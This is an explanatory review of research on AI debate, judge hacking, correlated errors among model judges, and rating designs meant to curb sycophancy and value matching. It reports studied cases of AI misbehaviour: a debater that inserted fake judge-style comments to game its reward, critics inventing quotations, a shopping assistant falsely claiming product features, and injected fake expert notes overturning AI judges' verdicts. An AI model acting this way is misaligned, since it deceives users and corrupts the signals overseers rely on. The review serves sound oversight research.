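*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements for each. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Such a belief makes related falsehoods more plausible, like the claim that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned the flights.

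Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In some experiments, several judges then discussed the question, either with one another or with two language models.

| Procedure | Correct at first | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
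| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Debate alone and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Consultancy made no significant difference, and discussion produced no reliable gain beyond that from the debate.

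The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce, while the consultancy group started at 51.3%. If many first answers were guesses, a second round of guessing alone would have moved the debate group towards 50%. Comparing final accuracy, 57.6% against 48.8%, is fairer. But the percentages imply only about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and chance could produce a nine-point gap between groups that small.

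In another experiment, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, though Carro and colleagues see the result as evidence that corrections carry over to related questions.

In the confidence-weighted vote, a judge who was 90% sure counted for more than one who was 60% sure. Carro and colleagues calculated both kinds of vote from answers that people had already given in the debate and discussion experiments. Individually, those people averaged 61.3% after debate, so simple voting added about one point and weighting about four. Debate accounted for most of the improvement. Weighting helped because confident answers were right more often, with those given at 75% confidence or higher right 74% of the time.

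That could change when values are involved. Carro and colleagues chose these topics partly because people were unfamiliar with them and so would have weaker prior beliefs. People who were less confident before the debate also seemed to gain slightly more from it, although the difference was not significant. A rater with a firm conviction about fairness or religious duty may be confident for reasons unrelated to whether a memo is sound, and a vote weighted by confidence would give that rater extra influence.

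### When the judge is a language model

Carro and colleagues repeated the tests with eight language models as judges. Without any added belief, the models already answered most questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

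The researchers then wrote true or false general beliefs into the judges' instructions. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Debate apparently strengthened the error in the last two models.

However, a belief assigned by a prompt is a poor substitute for a real conviction. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first half of those instructions. The results are therefore better evidence about judges given a slanted rubric than about judges with values of their own.

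Panels of models did little better. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels that did not need to agree, 25.8% of judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with a wrong answer corrected it.

Discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the diverse panels varied both models and personas, it is unclear which made the difference. The researchers did not test simple voting in diverse panels.

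### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Value exploitation during a debate is one form of it. Carro and colleagues describe a paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026), who argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same bias.

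The hope that a jury will judge better than a single juror goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If each juror is right more often than not and jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

Suppose each judge is right about 70% of answers (the numbers in this example are invented). In the middle column below, judges err independently. In the right-hand column, one answer in five contains a moral appeal that misleads every judge. Each judge is independently right about 87.5% of the other answers, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

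| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 80% |

With three judges, scattered mistakes and a shared blind spot produce almost the same results, so a small trial could easily miss the blind spot. Adding judges removes the scattered mistakes but not the shared ones. A weaker appeal can do more damage to a large panel than to a single judge. If it misleads each judge independently 60% of the time, a single judge gets 40% of such answers right, but a majority of nine gets only 27% right.

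Variety among the judges helps much more than a larger panel. Suppose a panel of three has one judge whom the appeal misleads 60% of the time, and two who don't share the value and err 20% of the time. The majority is right 77% of the time, compared with 35% if all three are as susceptible as the first. To choose such a panel, a developer would need to know which differences between judges matter for a given appeal. Judges who dislike an appeal may also reject sound answers that contain it.

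### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A developer could try to get this variety by using models from different companies. Several studies from 2026 suggest that it provides less independence than one might expect. A common way to express this is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If ρ is 1, they count as one.

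*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them together equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The errors were also systematic, since about half of the unanimous mistakes came from wrongly applying the label "contradiction".

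The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, at 3.51 effective judges. The researchers had predicted that models from the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors than others. Neither factor explained the overall pattern, although family mattered on one dataset. Two judges trained identically except for the random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but different models still share a good deal of error.

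In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found much higher correlations between one model's repeated votes on the same question. On one benchmark, these ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors, but the very high correlations apply only to repeated votes from one model.

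The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points, at three times the cost. None of these studies measured errors caused by moral appeals. Models that learned from similar text and similar ratings may well prefer some of the same moral vocabulary. If they do, a unanimous panel would be weak evidence that an answer matching their values is sound.

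### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In the experiments with human judges, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Training on verdicts is a harder test because it rewards whatever the judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts for training instead of people's.

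In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward r, the share of eight judge votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, another copy of the model then criticized the solution and earned 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments made to look as if the judge had written them, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

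In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training leads to judge hacking by default. In some runs they had also instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the damage.

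A word limit can curb padding, but it would do little against value matching, because a debater can invoke the judge's favorite principle in half a sentence. In mathematics, a critic can also look for a definite flaw, such as a skipped step. Kenton and colleagues caution that an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from sycophantic or merely plausible arguments when a question has no objective answer.

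### Debaters who know what the judge believes

The studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues tested whether people who were wrong about a fact could correct their mistake after hearing both sides, not whether they could resist a debater who tailored a false case to their values. In the Carro study, the debaters received no information about the judges' beliefs and could not infer them, because the human judges read finished transcripts. The judges in the Rahman study could ask questions, which might have revealed their views, but the study did not measure whether GPT-4o used them. In the earlier experiment by Carro's group, models often switched to the side that suited a judge described in the prompt, so they can use such information.

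Carro and colleagues avoided moral questions because questions on which people have strong convictions often have no agreed answer. Without one, researchers can't score a change of mind as an improvement. They could get around this by planting a factual error in a moral argument, as with the budget in the lunch memo.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing deliberate manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In debates about detective stories with known culprits, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, using an early anchor, extra length, jargon or a logical fallacy. They did this equally often for the true and false accusations.

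The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant by itself. Speaking order had a larger effect than any single trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

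However, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's turns and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a straw man or empty jargon. They also kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one language model. The 8.6 points therefore measure how susceptible people are to selected tricks that go unanswered, and a live opponent might reduce the effect.

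Exposing manipulation may help judges resist it. Of the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side, 48% chose it, compared with 63% of the others. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone, and they did not tailor any argument to an individual judge. Their experiment shows that rhetoric can still sway people in an adversarial format, but it doesn't estimate the effect of appeals to a judge's own values.

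### When both sides court the same values

An opponent might also copy the appeal instead of exposing it. In an invented example, the truthful side has an advantage of 1 in log-odds when both sides argue plainly, so it wins 73% of the time. Appealing to the judge's values adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever side does it. If both sides do it, the appeals cancel, but the judge checks less carefully, so the truthful side's advantage falls to 0.5. The table shows how often the truthful side wins in each case.

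| | False side argues plainly | False side appeals to the judge's values |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful side argues plainly | 73% | 38% |
| Truthful side appeals to the judge's values | 92% | 62% |

Each debater does better by appealing to the judge's values, whatever the other does, so training would push both to do it. The honest debater would then win 62% of debates, compared with 73% if neither made the appeal. An honest debater who refused to use the judge's moral language would do worse, winning only 38% against an opponent who used it. If matched appeals cancelled out without affecting how carefully the judge checked, the honest debater would still win 73%. Whether matched appeals are harmless therefore depends on how much they affect the judge's checking, which persuasion experiments have not established.

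For the appeals to cancel out, both sides must also be able to make them equally well. In a debate over whether a town should fund free lunches for every pupil or only for poor families, both sides can invoke fairness. But if the debate is about whether to fund the lunches at all, a judge devoted to equal treatment may find one side's appeal far more natural. The answer the judge favored at the start then has the advantage, even if the other side has better evidence.

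Two debaters who appeal to the same values may also leave a shared assumption unchallenged. If the judge is certain that free lunches improve school results, both sides may build on that belief, because questioning it risks losing the judge's goodwill. In the original game, both agents may give the same answer, and then neither gains by arguing that the answer is wrong. A critic whose only task is to find fault, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, still has a reason to challenge the assumption, but it can win only if the judge will listen. Adding judges who don't hold the belief would give the critic someone to persuade.

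## Which ways of collecting and scoring ratings resist value matching?

A critic in a debate still needs a judge who will listen. Developers can also keep the same answers and change who rates them, what the rater sees, or how a rating becomes a reward. Some of these changes take little extra effort, while others require several times as many ratings or a long wait.

### Independent raters

The easiest change is to give each prompt to a rater who didn't write it and whose views the model can't guess from it. In the invented pool where 60% of raters hold view P and 40% hold view Q, this cuts the reward lead of the favored slant from 1.39 to 0.24. The remaining lead favors the majority's slant, which the model would give to every user. If the developer counts the two groups equally, each slant wins half of the comparisons and the lead falls to zero.

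Equal weighting works here only because both groups favor their own slant equally strongly. In the variant where P's supporters pick their own slant 55% of the time and Q's supporters pick theirs 95% of the time, the Q slant wins 65% of comparisons before weighting and 70% after. To remove the slant, the developer would have to give P's supporters 90% of the weight. A developer may have to choose between weighting the groups equally and making the reward neutral. Both options require asking raters about their politics or religion, which some will refuse to discuss.

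Even when the rater's identity is hidden, a prompt can give clues to the rater's values. A company that assigns prompts by language, country or subject may accidentally pair prompt authors with like-minded raters. For instance, it may send questions about church budgets to people who chose religion as a topic. After heavy training, even a faint clue to the rater's values can produce a strong slant. Random assignment avoids this problem, but a randomly chosen rater may know less about the subject and miss errors that the prompt's author would have caught.

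Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters produce less sycophantic models, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded offer one indirect clue. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreeable answers was 7.8 points when the user's claim was low-stakes and 16.3 points when it was high-stakes. In HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers choose as if they were the user, the preference was 12.5 points for low-stakes claims and 2.9 points for high-stakes ones. People may want reassurance most when the problem is their own, and be stricter when they are only standing in for the user. But the two datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

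Independent raters can still reward agreement out of kindness to the user. A developer could reduce this by deleting the user's opinion from the prompt before the rater sees it, so that a rater comparing two lunch memos wouldn't know which side the user was on. But it would then be harder for the rater to judge whether an answer addressed the user's concern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest recruiting more representative raters and then reweighting the comparisons so that agreement isn't rewarded most in cases where the user needed correcting.

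### Approval from people who usually disagree

A stricter design rewards an answer only if raters with opposed views both approve of it, which researchers call bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they built when the company was still called Twitter. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and a statistical model predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

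predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The last term, i_n, is the approval that the general tendency, leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls i_n "Note Helpfulness". The system labels a note helpful and shows it to the public if i_n is at least 0.40.

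The system infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone. It places raters close together if they judge the same notes alike. The fitting procedure also penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_u and f_n. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where possible, and a note gets a high i_n only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

Suppose 90% of raters belong to group A, at +1 on the viewpoint scale, and 10% belong to group B, at −1. Let μ be 0.40, and let every rater have average leniency. If we ignore the penalties, two lunch memos could score as follows.

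| | Rating from group A | Rating from group B | Average rating | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo that appeals to group A's values | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Memo that both groups find useful | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

An ordinary average gives the memos the same score. The factor model attributes 0.40 of group A's rating of the first memo to shared viewpoint, and only the second memo passes the threshold.

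Wojcik and colleagues tested the system by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. In a survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by this method made readers 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen only because they won at least 84% of contributors' votes. Republicans in particular found the method's choices more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. The researchers had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the 41% probably overstates the chosen algorithm's effect. A later survey of 15,935 people found a reduction of about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment on the live site, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

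These are good results for a system that had to satisfy both parties. However, the surveys measured whether a note made readers less likely to agree with the post, on the assumption that the post was misleading, so a persuasive but wrong note would have counted as a success.

The method also needs many ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found a median of 37 ratings per note. Most preference datasets for AI have far fewer ratings per answer. Even five ratings for each of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment would require about 1.2 million judgments. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that the voting also takes time. A developer might collect many ratings for only a sample of answers and train a reward model to predict i_n for the rest, but none of these studies trained a language model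 this way.

Critics object that requiring broad approval favors bland content. X had published only 10.85% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Words such as "giveaway" were typical of published notes near the political midpoint. This shows that bridging works best on subjects where people already agree. Andreou and Sirivianos did not test wording or tone, so their results don't show that bland wording helps. This problem could be worse for an AI assistant. Community Notes can leave a post without a note, but an assistant has to say something when a user asks about immigration, and the answer that offends neither side may be the least informative.

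A single scale of viewpoints may also be too crude. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale would not automatically get more of these divisive notes published, since their i_n was low whether the model used one scale or two. But it would let a developer see that a note had united left and right while dividing people who trust health agencies from people who don't. AI answers might divide religious and secular raters in a similar way.

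How a system treats dissenting raters matters too. In September 2022, Twitter began to tie contributors' privileges to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, which may have changed who took part. But among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint also fell, from 0.79 to 0.53, as one would expect if some had started to side with the majority.

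A company that drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues creates the same incentive and loses the disagreement that bridging depends on. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are after the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency, which would let a reliable dissenter keep their influence.

The model's most serious limitation for value matching is that it can detect only appeals that divide raters. Suppose a memo with the wrong budget opens with a line about hungry children that both groups love, and everyone gives it 0.90. Its f_n is zero, so the whole bonus goes into i_n, which rises to 0.50. The flawed memo then scores higher than the useful one in the table. An AI trained on i_n would learn to use universal appeals instead of partisan ones.

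### Swapping the values and keeping the substance

A developer can also test for value matching directly by changing the values in a prompt or an answer, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. Tests of political even-handedness do this with pairs of prompts, such as requests for one essay in favor of a policy and another against it. The tester checks whether both responses are equally thorough and careful.

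The simplest version removes the user's opinion from the prompt. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a person who leaves no tip when collecting food and asks whether this is wrong. With neutral wording, the assistant said the person was not in the wrong in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it agreed with the user in 4 of 5. Repeated attempts matter because a model's answers vary by chance, so a single pair could differ even if the opinion had no effect.

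*From Constitutions to Control* builds the same comparison into a reward. To score an answer for sycophancy, the grader also looks at fresh answers to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion and checks whether the substance differs. This shows whether the model agrees with the user because it reached the same conclusion itself or because the user stated an opinion. It also multiplies the amount of text the developer has to generate and grade.

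The same method can test evaluators. In the invented table at the start, value matching raised approval of flawed answers from 40% to 60%. A developer could use a figure like this to decide which raters or judges need more training, or could build the swap into every score.

For instance, the developer could have each answer rewritten in two moral vocabularies and average the two scores. Flawed answers would then score 50% and sound ones 72.5%, whichever vocabulary the model had used, so the model would gain nothing by matching the rater's values. Without the rewriting, a sound answer that didn't match the rater's values would score only 10 points higher than a flawed one that did. Rating only the unmatched version would widen the gap between sound and flawed answers to 30 points, because raters check more carefully when an answer doesn't match their values. But the developer would need to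 know which version matches which rater.

It is hard to rewrite a text to appeal to different values without changing anything else. Replacing "fairness" with "thrift" in the lunch memo changes the argument, and one of the two arguments may be better. A language model that does the rewriting could also fix the budget error or add a new one. In a sermon or a campaign speech, the values are the substance, so there is no separate content to hold constant.

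Tests of even-handedness can also miss errors that a model makes for both sides. A model could write one memo that flatters liberals and another that flatters conservatives equally, with the same wrong total in both. The memos would pass a test that compared only tone, length and willingness to help. To catch the error, the tester has to plant or look for flaws in both versions as well as compare them.

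### Rating after the consequences are known

Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the rater has seen what followed from the advice. This gives the rater evidence that doesn't depend on how trustworthy the adviser seems. For example, a rater inclined to approve a memo because it sounds fair might reconsider after learning that the town spent its whole budget in the first year.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why the delay helps. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the AI's own answer shapes that expectation. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards answers that raise false hopes. A rating given after the outcome depends much less on those hopes. Because real outcomes can be slow or harmful, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate them. The simulation may be inaccurate, but if it doesn't treat the AI's answer as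 evidence about the world, exaggerating won't raise the AI's rating.

One experiment compared immediate and delayed ratings of a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. The customer chose a product and rated the conversation, either at once or after finding out whether the product had that feature. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

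The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. The result is strong evidence that timing matters when an answer contains claims the user can't check. However, the experiment didn't involve anyone's moral convictions, since the experimenters assigned each requirement and people could see clearly from the outcome whether the product met it. Hindsight training only slightly improved the score on a general test of sycophancy, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

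Outcomes are also hard to collect. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that developers rarely measure long-term results and struggle to turn them into training signals, while ratings of a single conversation are easy to collect. The full results of a three-year lunch scheme would arrive long after the developer had replaced the model. Luck adds noise, since a sound plan can fail in a recession. A developer can often avoid the wait by checking the parts of an answer that have a definite result. A short program could multiply $1.08 million by three and reject the memo before any rater saw it.

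This approach doesn't work for pure questions of value. Liang and colleagues could calculate a customer's benefit because each customer had a fixed requirement. Suppose instead that two people disagree about whether a town should feed every child or keep taxes low. After three years, they may agree on how many meals were served and how much tax was paid, yet each may still think the results prove them right, because those figures can't establish whether feeding the children was worth the taxes. A developer who picks the measure of success in advance is already taking a side in that disagreement.

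Raters' values can still influence ratings made in hindsight. When the results are mixed, raters may find the evidence for their own side more convincing, as participants did in the classic experiment on the death penalty. A model that simulates future outcomes may also be biased toward certain policies, and could predict better results for them.

### Rubrics and automated judges

Replacing raters with a language model and a written list of criteria removes the influence of individual raters' convictions, at least in principle, and makes the standard visible. But somebody still has to write the criteria, and criteria that stress an admirable value can end up rewarding agreement. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics stressing values such as empathy, which the researchers had picked as likely to cause trouble, produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement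 than rubrics stressing the opposite values.

The effect was largest for supportiveness (5.98 points), followed by narrative integrity (4.66) and social harmony (3.97). The wording of the rubrics may explain these differences. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", and another required the judge to treat users as the authority on their own situation.

The average gap rose from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000 and was still growing when training stopped. Before training on a rubric, developers should check it for phrases that reward validation and test it on cases where the user is wrong.

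*From Constitutions to Control* tries to make such faults easier to find and correct. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for its models into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. In their experiments they used 89 of these. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is a judge's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers first estimated the weights from a model's own rankings of answers, then changed some of them by hand.

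One of those weights penalized sycophancy. To measure its effect, the researchers had models rate the same poem, mathematical solution or argument both when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested. The difference also shrank for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge scored sycophancy imprecisely.

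In another experiment, which may be more relevant to raters' own values, the researchers altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on. The rubric-based ones mostly didn't, because they had a criterion for whether an answer treated men and women differently but none for which sex it favored. By the same reasoning, a reward model whose rubric has no criterion for moral vocabulary has little way to learn that raters like talk of fairness. It could still pick up that preference through a related criterion, such as warmth.

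How well the weights work depends on the people who set them. By raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones, or the reverse, the researchers could move a model across roughly the whole political range of existing models. A developer could use the same weights to remove a slant or to add one. The method also hasn't been tested under strong training pressure. The researchers chose the best answers from fixed sets and trained models to imitate them, so the models had little opportunity to learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

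AI judges can be misled even when they can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases to verify another AI's work. The researchers added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then marked the work as failed anyway. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge likewise found the right answer but deferred to the supposed expert.

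A one-line warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented many harmful reversals, but also many helpful corrections. On tasks that the judge would have got right without a note, the warning cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. On tasks that the judge would have got wrong, where the note was true, it cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. These figures imply that the warning improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of the cases where it and the note disagree. The judge might well fall below that if the notes came from a good human reviewer. However, only about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation, so much of what the warning removed was deference to notes that happened to be right.

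The notes appealed to authority, not to moral values, and Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the warning. An answer that matches a judge's leanings contains no verdict for the judge to ignore. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that access to evidence alone will protect a judge, and it suggests that shielding judges from influence can also keep good advice from them.

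### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If ratings give agreement an unearned bonus, a developer can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more often with false views than it did before. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user's false view in prompt x, and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

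and the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. The penalty is zero if training would not increase agreement without it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that satisfy the condition, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the model that ordinary training would produce.

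In the earlier example, the base model agrees 30% of the time and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^β, so λ* = (1/β) · β = 1. A penalty of 1 cancels the bonus exactly, so the model still agrees 30% of the time after training, whatever β is. A penalty of 2 would lower that rate to 14% at β = 1.

Real answers earn different bonuses, so the right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the example where raters like tactful agreement and detest crude flattery, λ* is zero under very weak training, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 10. A developer who kept the penalty at 0.30 while training at β = 10 would see agreement rise from 30% to just over 50%.

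The formula also requires a detector that recognizes agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest an LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. They warn that agreement is often implicit, as when an answer presents only the facts that suit the user, and that a model under training may exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers in the 30% example, perhaps the subtlest ones, those answers keep their bonus.

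| Training pressure | Agreement with a perfect detector | Agreement if the detector misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 30% | 33% |
| β = 2 | 30% | 41% |
| β = 10 | 30% | Over 99% |

Under strong pressure, the model learns to almost always agree, in the way the detector misses. A developer who measured success with the same detector would think the penalty had worked.

Experiments with real detectors have had mixed results. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to cancel the direction in reward models' internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. The rate at which a reward model switched from preferring the right answer to preferring a user's wrong suggestion fell from 36.5% to 16.0%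 for one model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on a set of mathematics questions.

Applying the penalty too broadly is also harmful. It should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs to know which users are wrong. A penalty on every prompt would make the model less likely to confirm true claims. It might also stop the model from learning from users, who sometimes have good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable unless the model can still revise its answers for good reasons.

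As defined, the penalty doesn't discourage appeals to the rater's own values. If a town official asks a neutral question and receives a memo full of the rater's favorite principles, A is zero because the user expressed no view to agree with. The same mathematics would work with a detector of the raters' moral vocabulary. In the earlier example where raters miss flaws in answers that match their values, the right penalty on matching at β = 2 is 1.28, which would reduce the share of flawed answers from 44% to 23%. Raters who noticed every flaw would reduce it to 12%. The penalty achieves less because it can't make raters check the matched answers that remain.

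### Which designs address which kind of mirroring?

Developers can combine these designs. For example, a program could check the sums in a lunch memo before independent raters from opposed groups score a plainly worded version of the memo. The table shows what each design can do about a model that mirrors the user's stated view, the rater's own values or the criteria given to an automated judge.

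| Design | User's stated view | Rater's own values | Judge's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | Removes the reward for self-agreement, but not for kindness to the user | Hides the individual rater; the pool's slant remains unless weighting cancels it | No effect |
| Approval across opposed groups | Helps if the view divides raters | Removes the reward for divisive appeals, but not for shared ones | No effect if all judges use the same rubric |
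| Value swaps | Detects changes in the answer when the user's opinion changes | Detects changes in the score when the moral vocabulary changes | Detects a judge's leanings, but not a bad criterion that applies to both versions |
| Hindsight and outcome checks | Work for claims with a checkable result | Work for flaws with a checkable result, but not for pure value questions | Can expose a rubric that rewards bad results |
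| Rubrics and automated judges | Help if the rubric penalizes unwarranted agreement | Replace raters' values with those of the rubric's author and the judge | Create this target, but make the criteria visible and adjustable |
| Agreement penalty | Works as far as the detector does | Needs a separate detector for the raters' values | Adds a detector that the model can learn to evade |
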